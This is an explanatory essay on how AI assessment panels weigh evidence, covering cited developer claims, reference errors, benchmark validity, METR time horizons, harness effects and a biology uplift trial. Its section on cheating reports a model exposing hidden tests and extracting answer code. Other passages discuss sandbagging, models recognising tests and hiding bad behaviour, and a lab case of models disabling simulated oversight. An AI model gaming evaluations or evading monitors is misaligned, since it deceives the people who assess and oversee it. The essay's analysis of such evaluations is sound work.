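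Even a simple number, such as how many people use AI, can be hard to establish. The UN Panel writes that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had put the number of people using leading systems at 700 million or more. Both figures are plausible, but the panel acknowledges in a footnote that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms, and adding up the companies' own figures would count anyone who uses two services twice.

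When a panel cannot check a claim, it can ask the developer for access, look for independent confirmation, attribute the claim to the developer, or leave it out. The UN Panel did too little of this in its box on the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The box states as fact that the model "uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD", an operating system known for its security. Its sources for the model's discoveries are an Anthropic announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model on the Firefox browser. The panel had warned twenty pages earlier that assurance about safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

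A polemical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, attacks the box for this, though it counts a third company source that the panel cites elsewhere but not in the box. The blogger also accuses the panel of ignoring results from April 2026 in which another organisation, AISLE, reproduced the showcase discoveries with eight openly available models. If so, the panel should have discussed those results, but it would first have needed to check whether the models searched the whole program or were shown the faulty passage, which makes the task much easier.

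The blogger wants a rule that no claim about capability enters a UN assessment "on vendor citation alone". This is too strict, since a developer may be the only one to have tested a model before its release, and a panel that waited for others to test it would leave governments unprepared. The sources in the box also differ in strength. Mozilla knows how many security bugs it fixed in Firefox (423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025), so it can vouch for that number in a way that Anthropic can't. The volunteers who maintain OpenBSD could have confirmed the age of the flaw. For the other claims, it would have been enough to write "Anthropic reports that".

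Attribution also keeps a claim from being stated more broadly than its source supports. The UN Panel writes that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code", citing a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about Google. The Panel applies one company's statement about itself to AI developers in general, and the word "reportedly" doesn't tell readers who made the statement.

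### Evidence from rich, English-speaking countries

The UN Panel acknowledges that the research it uses on the effects of AI concentrates on high-income countries and English-language use, and that economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal work. It warns that policies based on such studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

Its own examples show that findings can differ greatly between countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The two studies looked at different groups of workers, so institutions may explain only part of the gap. Still, a panel that had read only the American study could easily have reported a general decline, and neither study provides much evidence about workers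 such as market traders in Lagos.

A model's safety also depends on the language in which people use it. Machine translation from or into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Readers in Addis Ababa should therefore check which languages the testers used before relying on a study that found a model refuses nearly all dangerous requests.

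The evidence tilts towards richer countries for two reasons. First, researchers have carried out fewer studies in poorer countries, partly because fewer people there use AI. Bengio and colleagues put adoption at probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A panel can't fix this by searching harder and can only ask others to fund more studies. Second, panels miss studies that do exist because they search in English. Nearly every title in the UN Panel's list is in English, although the Panel's members come from 37 countries. Asking each member to search in their own languages would take little effort and might find local trials that no English database lists.

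### Tracing one claim to its origin

The UN Panel argues that AI programmes must fit local conditions, and cites a health assistant in "a national digital health application". According to the panel, the assistant "has demonstrated 93% diagnostic accuracy on first-line patient triage", compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should go. The panel does not name the product or the country.

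Reference 184 in the UN report leads to an article in a trade magazine, Scientific Computing World, titled *SberHealth’s GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*. The article's standfirst reads "SBER claims", but the UN report presents the company's claim as a demonstration. Sber is a Russian bank with a large technology business, and the assistant runs on its GigaChat model. The panel's reference list shortens the article's title and omits the company's name, which appears only in the web address.

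Salmon (2025) describes the test in *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses*. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow drew 30 cases at random from the New England Journal of Medicine. The assistant received each patient's sex, age and symptoms, then questioned a simulated patient and requested test results until it settled on a diagnosis. It got 28 of the 30 right (93%). AIRI had helped to develop the assistant, and its researchers called the experiment exploratory. A search will also return a copy of Salmon's article on the outlet's Australian site, which adds no support.

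The test therefore measured diagnosis, and Salmon's account doesn't cover triage. The cases included Whipple disease and aceruloplasminemia, which are so rare that most family doctors never see either. People who open a health app mostly have more common complaints, and the app has to identify which are urgent. Salmon reports that people had already used the assistant more than 160,000 times. Following up some of those users would provide far better evidence on triage than 30 journal cases.

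The 85% Sber used probably comes from Microsoft's test of its own diagnostic system. Salmon does not name the foreign system but writes that AIRI's method resembled that test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's system reached 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The test used 304 difficult cases from the same journal, on which experienced doctors averaged 20%. If the two percentages come from these two tests, nobody ran both systems on the same 30 cases, and one set may have been easier.

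Thirty cases are also too few to show which system is better. A system that gets 85.5% of such cases right in the long run would score 28 or more out of 30 about one time in six. With two more mistakes, the Russian assistant would have scored 87%, which is too close to 85.5% to have made a headline.

Later work from AIRI itself gives no reason to think the Russian model is better. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at SberHealth, compared several language models with seven physicians on 360 medical dialogues. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out best, but its lead over GigaChat-Max and OpenAI's GPT-4o was too small to be meaningful. The study tested the underlying models, not the finished assistant, so it doesn't refute Sber's claim. But the preprint came out about ten months before the UN report, so a search for other evidence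 on GigaChat in medicine could have found it.

A careful panel could have written: "In an exploratory test by an institute that helped develop it, a Russian health assistant correctly diagnosed 28 of 30 published cases with simulated patients. The test did not measure triage, and the 85% reported for a foreign system probably comes from a different set of cases." It would then have noticed that the example doesn't support its argument, because cases from an American journal can't show that a system suits local conditions in Russia. The panel's report already contained a better example, a programme in India that screened over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease and worked because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment.

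### Duplicate, misplaced and circular references

The UN Panel's reference list has 386 entries but only about 340 separate works, because about 40 works appear more than once and a few appear three or four times. In its section on information, for instance, the panel cites reference 130 for the claim that flattery by chatbots has documented consequences and reference 131 for the claim that it reinforces users' existing beliefs, but both entries are the same article in Science. Most likely several teams compiled their own lists and nobody merged them. The duplicates make the evidence look broader than it is, though they do not make the claims false.

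Other entries point to the wrong work. The panel writes that language models working together as agents could infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. It cites a 2019 law review article on deepfakes, which predates such agents, and a study of politicians who dismiss real scandals as fake. A fitting source, a 2026 article in Science on swarms of AI agents, appears twice in the list under other numbers. The panel supports its claim of gains from well-designed AI tools in schools with a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. References 345 and 346 list different authors and titles for the same web address, so at least one contains an error.

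Circular citation occurs when one assessment cites another as though the other had produced new evidence. It is hard to spot because each reference is correct on its own. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report series under three reference numbers, two of which are for the same 2026 edition. Some of these citations are harmless, such as the one for the idea of the evidence dilemma. But the panel also cites the 2026 edition for the statement that AI capabilities continue to progress, which Bengio and colleagues based on other people's measurements. If the next Safety Report cites the UN Panel for the same statement, readers will see two assessments in agreement, although neither produced new evidence. The panel could have cited the measurements directly, as it does for benchmark scores elsewhere in its report.

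Panels can catch most of these faults with little effort. Reference software finds exact duplicates in seconds, and the Safety Report's team thanks a named person for quality control of its citations. To find misplaced references, someone who did not draft the text can pick 30 references at random and check whether each work supports the sentence that cites it. If one reference in ten is faulty, the sample will include at least one of them about 96% of the time, and the panel will know to check the rest.

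## Turning test scores into statements about capability

Even a correct reference usually leads only to a score. For example, a model passed 80% of a set of tasks on a certain day, with certain software around it. A minister wants to know things like whether AI can now do a junior programmer's work. To answer that from the score, a panel has to make a series of assumptions, any of which can be wrong without changing the score.

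| What the panel assumes | How it can fail | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks and the scoring are sound | The scoring rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Whether anyone has audited the tasks |
| The model worked out its answers | It saw them in training or found them during the test | Whether the tasks are secret, and how testers scored cheating |
| The test still has room at the top | All strong models score near the maximum | The top scores and the width of the error range |
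| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Poor prompts, little computing time or limiting software held it back | The settings, and results under other settings |
| The model behaved as it would in use | It recognised the test and acted differently | Whether testers could read its reasoning |
| The tasks represent the ability in the sentence | A test of "reasoning" consists of school arithmetic | Some of the tasks themselves |
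| The ability carries over to real work | Real work is less tidy than the tasks | Studies of people doing the job |

### Whether a test measures what its name claims

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school maths word problems that its makers present as a test of reasoning. A model with a high score can solve such problems, but the claim that it can also reason about a contract or a diagnosis needs separate evidence.

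*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how well their makers deal with this problem. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these, excluded another 77 and answered a fixed set of questions about each of the rest.

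About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their tasks from easily available data, which can skew a test unintentionally. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles larger ones.

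Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If a model can solve 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on a random 100 of them will usually fall between 72 and 88. Two models that score 80 and 84 on such a test may therefore be equally good, even though a league table will rank one above the other.

The review's percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also records only what papers report, and a benchmark may be good even if its makers never discuss validity. Still, only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of validity, so for the others a panel has to make the case for validity itself or do without one.

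Naming the tasks instead of the ability is often enough. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths and object only when people extend the result to logical reasoning. A panel can avoid that overreach by writing that a model "solves school maths word problems".

### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems from real software projects. The model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues used it as the programming benchmark in a chart of how leading systems had improved since 2023.

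Twenty days after the Safety Report was published, OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which is known as contamination. In September Epoch AI, the research organisation whose data the Safety Report's chart used, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

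The auditors chose problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. They found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A programmer who solved everything correctly could lose up to 16 points to these faults, while a model that had memorised the published fixes could gain points it hadn't earned. Nobody knows how much memorisation raises scores, so the old scores can't be corrected simply by adjusting for the faulty problems. The problem is worse near the top of the scale, because a model can score much above 84% only by passing some of the faulty problems, which is easier to do from memory.

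OpenAI competes on this benchmark and may have had its own reasons for wanting to retire it, but the problems are public, so others can check its findings. The episode illustrates a warning in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) that "ubiquity of a benchmark or metric does not imply validity". Bengio and colleagues had already written that contamination can inflate scores and that most developers neither track nor disclose it. The caption under their chart doesn't repeat this warning, so readers may miss it when the chart is copied without the surrounding text, as often happens.

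METR, whose time horizons both AI panels cite, found such faults too when it revised its tasks in January 2026. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring contained errors (METR, 2026). It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's estimated time horizon then rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old error ranges, which is a reason to quote the range along with the estimate.

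Testers can reduce contamination by keeping tasks secret. About 85% of METR's tasks are private. Testers can also check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether scores fall. When researchers did this with GSM8K, scores fell significantly, which suggests that models had partly memorised the original questions.

Saturation is easier to spot. Once many models score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them. This has happened with MMLU, a set of undergraduate exam questions on which leading models exceed 90%. METR's tasks have a similar limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the revised set take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31. A model that completes most of the long tasks is beyond the range the set can measure well, and its estimate then depends on a few tasks and on guesses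 about how long people would need for them.

### Half an hour or five hours

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that would take skilled people from seconds to many hours. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original tasks. Both numbers come from the same runs and the same curve, but the first is almost eleven times the second. An official may expect AI to take over an afternoon's work or only to help with short tasks, depending on which number they read.

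The curve shows what happens in between. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and the two published points for Opus 4.5 (289 and 27 minutes) are enough to reconstruct it:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^0.585)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time in minutes that a skilled person needs for the task. The formula gives about 71% for a one-hour task, 63% for two hours and 43% for eight hours. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no cutoff at which the model stops being able to do the work.

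The 2026 Safety Report states in its list of key developments that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. This agrees with METR's 80% figure for Opus 4.5 and with the 25 minutes at 80% that Bengio and colleagues give later. They also give a figure of just over two hours at 50%, so they chose the more cautious number for the list. (Their figures probably describe GPT-5, for which METR originally estimated 138 minutes at 50%.) But "reliably" is a misleading word for a failure rate of one in five. Bengio and colleagues concede in their chapter on future capabilities that 80% is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions, but many officials will read only the list of key developments.

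Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to notice, according to a note published by METR (2026). Extending the time-horizon study's curve for Opus 4.5 to 98% gives a horizon of about 22 seconds. That number is too unreliable to quote because METR's tasks cannot support it, so how long a task the model can do with near-certain success is unknown. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones among them.

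The published figures are also imprecise. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the revised tasks, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The figures also depend on the shape of the curve, which a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten, pushing the 50% and 80% horizons apart. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, reducing the gap between them from elevenfold to less than fourfold.

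Even the ranking of models can depend on the success rate used. At 50%, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for which METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes. At 80%, Opus 4.5 was slightly behind, with 27 minutes compared with 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Neither difference is large relative to the error ranges, so a panel would do better to call the two models similar.

People commonly misread time horizons in two ways. A horizon of five hours measures human labour, and models usually finish much faster, so it doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours. It also doesn't apply to work in general, because METR's tasks mostly concern software and research. When METR's researchers used the same method for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

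### One model, two scores on the same day

Testers can put more or less effort into drawing out a model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. They choose the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and how much computation the model may use before it answers. They also choose the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and determines what information carries over from one step to the next.

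ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can matter. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial what the goal is and how the game works, and the score compares the number of actions with what people needed. In September 2026 the organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

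| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". With the Standard harness, changing the effort setting alone moves the score by 45 points, and oddly the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. The 99.9% result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

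OpenAI had already argued in July that the Standard harness was lowering its models' scores, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record grew long. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI staff changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it's a good one, because customers use the models with those settings switched on.

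ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes comparisons between companies fair because it gives them all the same minimal interface. It now publishes both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores. A panel needs the Standard score to compare Astra with a rival, but the Provider Adapter score is more informative for telling a minister what a customer could do with Astra. For dangerous abilities such as hacking, the strongest result matters most, because I expect attackers to look for the best harness they can find.

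Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in under three months.

Human results need to be interpreted with the same care. ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable if some people finish it, whereas the score also depends on how many actions a player needs. A claim that "AI has overtaken humans" should therefore specify which humans and which measure. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on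 96% of levels. But it adds that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and that it does not claim Astra is artificial general intelligence.

Sol's 7.8% also shows why a low score is weak evidence of inability. A success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure may be the testers' fault. Bengio and colleagues say that results on dangerous tasks depend so heavily on prompts and examples that it is hard to prove a system cannot do them. Yet their summary table has a heading for tasks that most experts agree AI "cannot perform". It would be more accurate to say that testers have not got any system to do these tasks.

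### Cheating, and models that recognise a test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

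| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, because finding the answer key is a different skill from writing the program. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

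METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A panel that cites this conclusion therefore relies partly on the developer's data. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

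A panel could write that METR failed to obtain a robust estimate because the model cheated so often. That statement is more useful than any of the three numbers. If the panel wants a number, 11.3 hours is the best choice because it follows METR's usual rule and so allows comparison with earlier models. The panel should also name the rule and give the interval.

A subtler problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models have also performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides a dangerous skill will look less capable than it is, and one that behaves well only under observation will look safer than it is.

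Testers can look for signs of this in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's chain of thought, and METR saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. The method works only if models write down what they are actually doing. METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

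METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade detection. A clean result from a very capable model could therefore mean that the model behaved well or that it hid its bad behaviour, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Panels should report whether the testers could read the model's reasoning, and treat a clean result as weaker evidence if they could not.

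### From the test to the job

Even if the tasks are sound, the model solved them honestly and the testers used good settings, the result describes performance on test tasks, which differ from ordinary work in ways that mostly favour the model. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained, have clear goals and require no knowledge of a particular company's code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original time-horizon paper, found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks.

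Automatic scoring widens the gap between performance on benchmarks and performance on real work. A program can check whether code runs, but a colleague also cares whether anyone can read and maintain it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise reports that performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. One reason to expect the gap to persist is that developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, so models get the most practice at the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

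The best evidence about jobs comes from watching people do them. In one experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools made them faster, but they took 19% longer on complex tasks. They used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that users' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Other studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found speed gains of 20–30% on certain programming tasks, so the effect probably varies with the task and the programmer's experience.

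In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A health minister would learn more from this kind of study than from another exam score, although such studies take longer and may describe a model that has since been replaced.

If no field study exists, a panel can say so in the same sentence as the score. It shouldn't lower the score by a standard amount, because nobody has measured an amount that holds across occupations.

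### What a capability statement must specify

The Safety Report's sentence about half-hour tasks could have read: "In METR's tests in 2025, the best AI agents completed about four in five software tasks that take a skilled professional half an hour. The tasks were self-contained and mostly scored by a program, so agents may succeed less often in ordinary jobs." This version is longer, but a minister can still read it aloud, and a reader a year later can tell what has changed.

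A statement about capability should specify:

- **Task:** what the model had to do and how the testers decided whether it had succeeded. "Software tasks with automatic scoring" is better than "coding", and "school maths problems" is better than "reasoning".
- **Success rate:** the rate and its margin of error, in words such as "four times in five" instead of "reliably". For a time horizon, this means stating whether it is the 50% or the 80% figure.
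- **Test conditions:** the harness, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, whether the tasks were secret, and how the testers treated cheating. When a sentence compares two models, the conditions should be the same for both.
- **Date:** when the test took place, with the versions of the model and the benchmark.
- **Who ran the test:** the developer or an outsider, and, for an outsider, whether the developer supplied data or could block publication.

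## Judging evidence of harm and risk

To judge harm and risk, a panel needs more than test scores, because a model can score well at finding software flaws without harming anyone. The other evidence ranges from fraud cases to thought experiments.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Typical bias | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident records | That a harm has happened, and how | Newsworthy cases get in, while dull or embarrassing ones stay out | Executives who paid fraudsters after hearing a cloned voice |
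| Observational data | How common something is, and what tends to accompany it | People misreport, and other causes may explain a pattern | A survey on intimate images faked without consent |
| Randomised trials | Whether access to AI made a difference | Too few participants, and tasks milder than the real threat | Novices in a biology laboratory, with and without AI |
| Laboratory demonstrations | That a system can behave in a certain way | Researchers adjust the set-up until the behaviour appears | Models that switch off a simulated oversight mechanism |
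| Threat models | Which steps lead to a harm, and where AI could help | Missing steps and guessed probabilities | A diagram of the stages of a biological weapons programme |
| Theoretical argument | What follows if certain assumptions hold | Nobody has tested the assumptions | The argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown |

The table doesn't rank the evidence. A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether AI caused a difference, but nobody can run one on a catastrophe. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. Panels make mistakes when they support a claim with the wrong kind of evidence.

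A press report can show that a pupil faked an intimate image of a classmate, but not how common this is. For that, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them without consent. The survey gives a rate because the researchers counted everyone they asked, but that rate may be too low, since victims don't always know that an image exists or want to tell a stranger.

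Threat models came to AI from nuclear and aerospace engineering. Engineers break an accident down into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that this works when people can list the possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI operates in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error, so the list is never complete. They also find few methods for estimating the probability of catastrophic AI scenarios.

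Small differences in the guesses can greatly change the overall estimate. If an attack needs five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time, but at 80% per step it succeeds 33% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker skilled enough for the first step is more likely to manage the second. When a panel takes a probability from a threat model, readers should check where the number for each step came from.

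The best-known theoretical argument about loss of control is instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a system has, it can usually pursue that goal better if it keeps running and gains resources, so a capable system might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it that aim. The argument assumes that the system pursues its goals consistently, and researchers need experiments to find out how far current models do. They can test the argument, but they can't use it to estimate the probability of loss of control.

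### Which risks have robust evidence

In the introduction to the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, "now have robust empirical evidence". For others, particularly those that may come with future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

There is robust evidence that people use AI for fraud and abuse, but weak evidence on how often they do. Bengio and colleagues write in their executive summary that there is little systematic data on how common and how severe the harms from AI-generated content are.

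The evidence on cyberattacks has a similar gap. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Security analyses by AI companies show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools. Neither shows that AI has made attacks more frequent. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection, and that reports of attacks are rarely enough to attribute the trend to AI with confidence.

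The strong evidence on manipulation comes from experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's beliefs, and there is much less evidence from everyday life. The evidence on biological weapons and loss of control is mostly tests, laboratory work and argument. Each of these risks has its own section in the Safety Report, so a reader who sees only the table of contents could think the evidence for them is equally good. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe.

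### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In discussing biological risk, Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A novice who consults such a model may still fail in the laboratory, because the work also requires manual skill and the ability to spot what has gone wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.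 Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many people completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

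| Measure | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with language models did slightly worse on the main measure, but there were only nine successes in total, too few for the difference to mean anything. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten successes instead of five. For an 80% chance, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group.

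The 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the low completion rates. It uses more of the data by combining the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all, and a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 (AI made success about a quarter less likely) and 2.62. Both intervals in the table end at 2.62, but one is for completing the whole sequence and the other is for a typical single task.

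Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who completed the cell task did so about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the advantage in the cell task was statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. A panel should be wary of this last figure because, although random assignment makes the full groups comparable, the people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, and in different ways in each group.

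A panel could write: "In a randomised trial in mid-2025, access to leading AI models did not measurably raise the share of novices who completed a sequence of virus-production tasks. Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. Later analyses suggest a modest benefit."

A synthesis could not conclude from this trial that AI gives novices no help, because the trial probably would have missed a doubling in their chance of success. It also could not conclude that AI makes a biological attack 1.4 times as likely. That estimate is for success at a laboratory task, and the researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which may stop far more people. The participants also worked alone and could not study at home, so the trial is poor evidence about a determined team, and it did not test experts.

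The study's date also limits the result. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Users are also likely to improve, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The need for practical skill may change more slowly than the models do. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any language model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

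By the end of 2026, the trial supports a claim about the models of mid-2025. It also supports a more lasting claim, that test scores can overstate how much a model helps an untrained person. A panel that wants to describe newer models needs a trial of those models.

The trial appeared on 18 February 2026. The Safety Report, published 15 days earlier, mentions an unreported uplift study, probably this trial, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Registering the main measure in advance and hiding group assignments from the assessors also made it hard for anyone to steer the result.

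### Safeguards that rest on uncertainty

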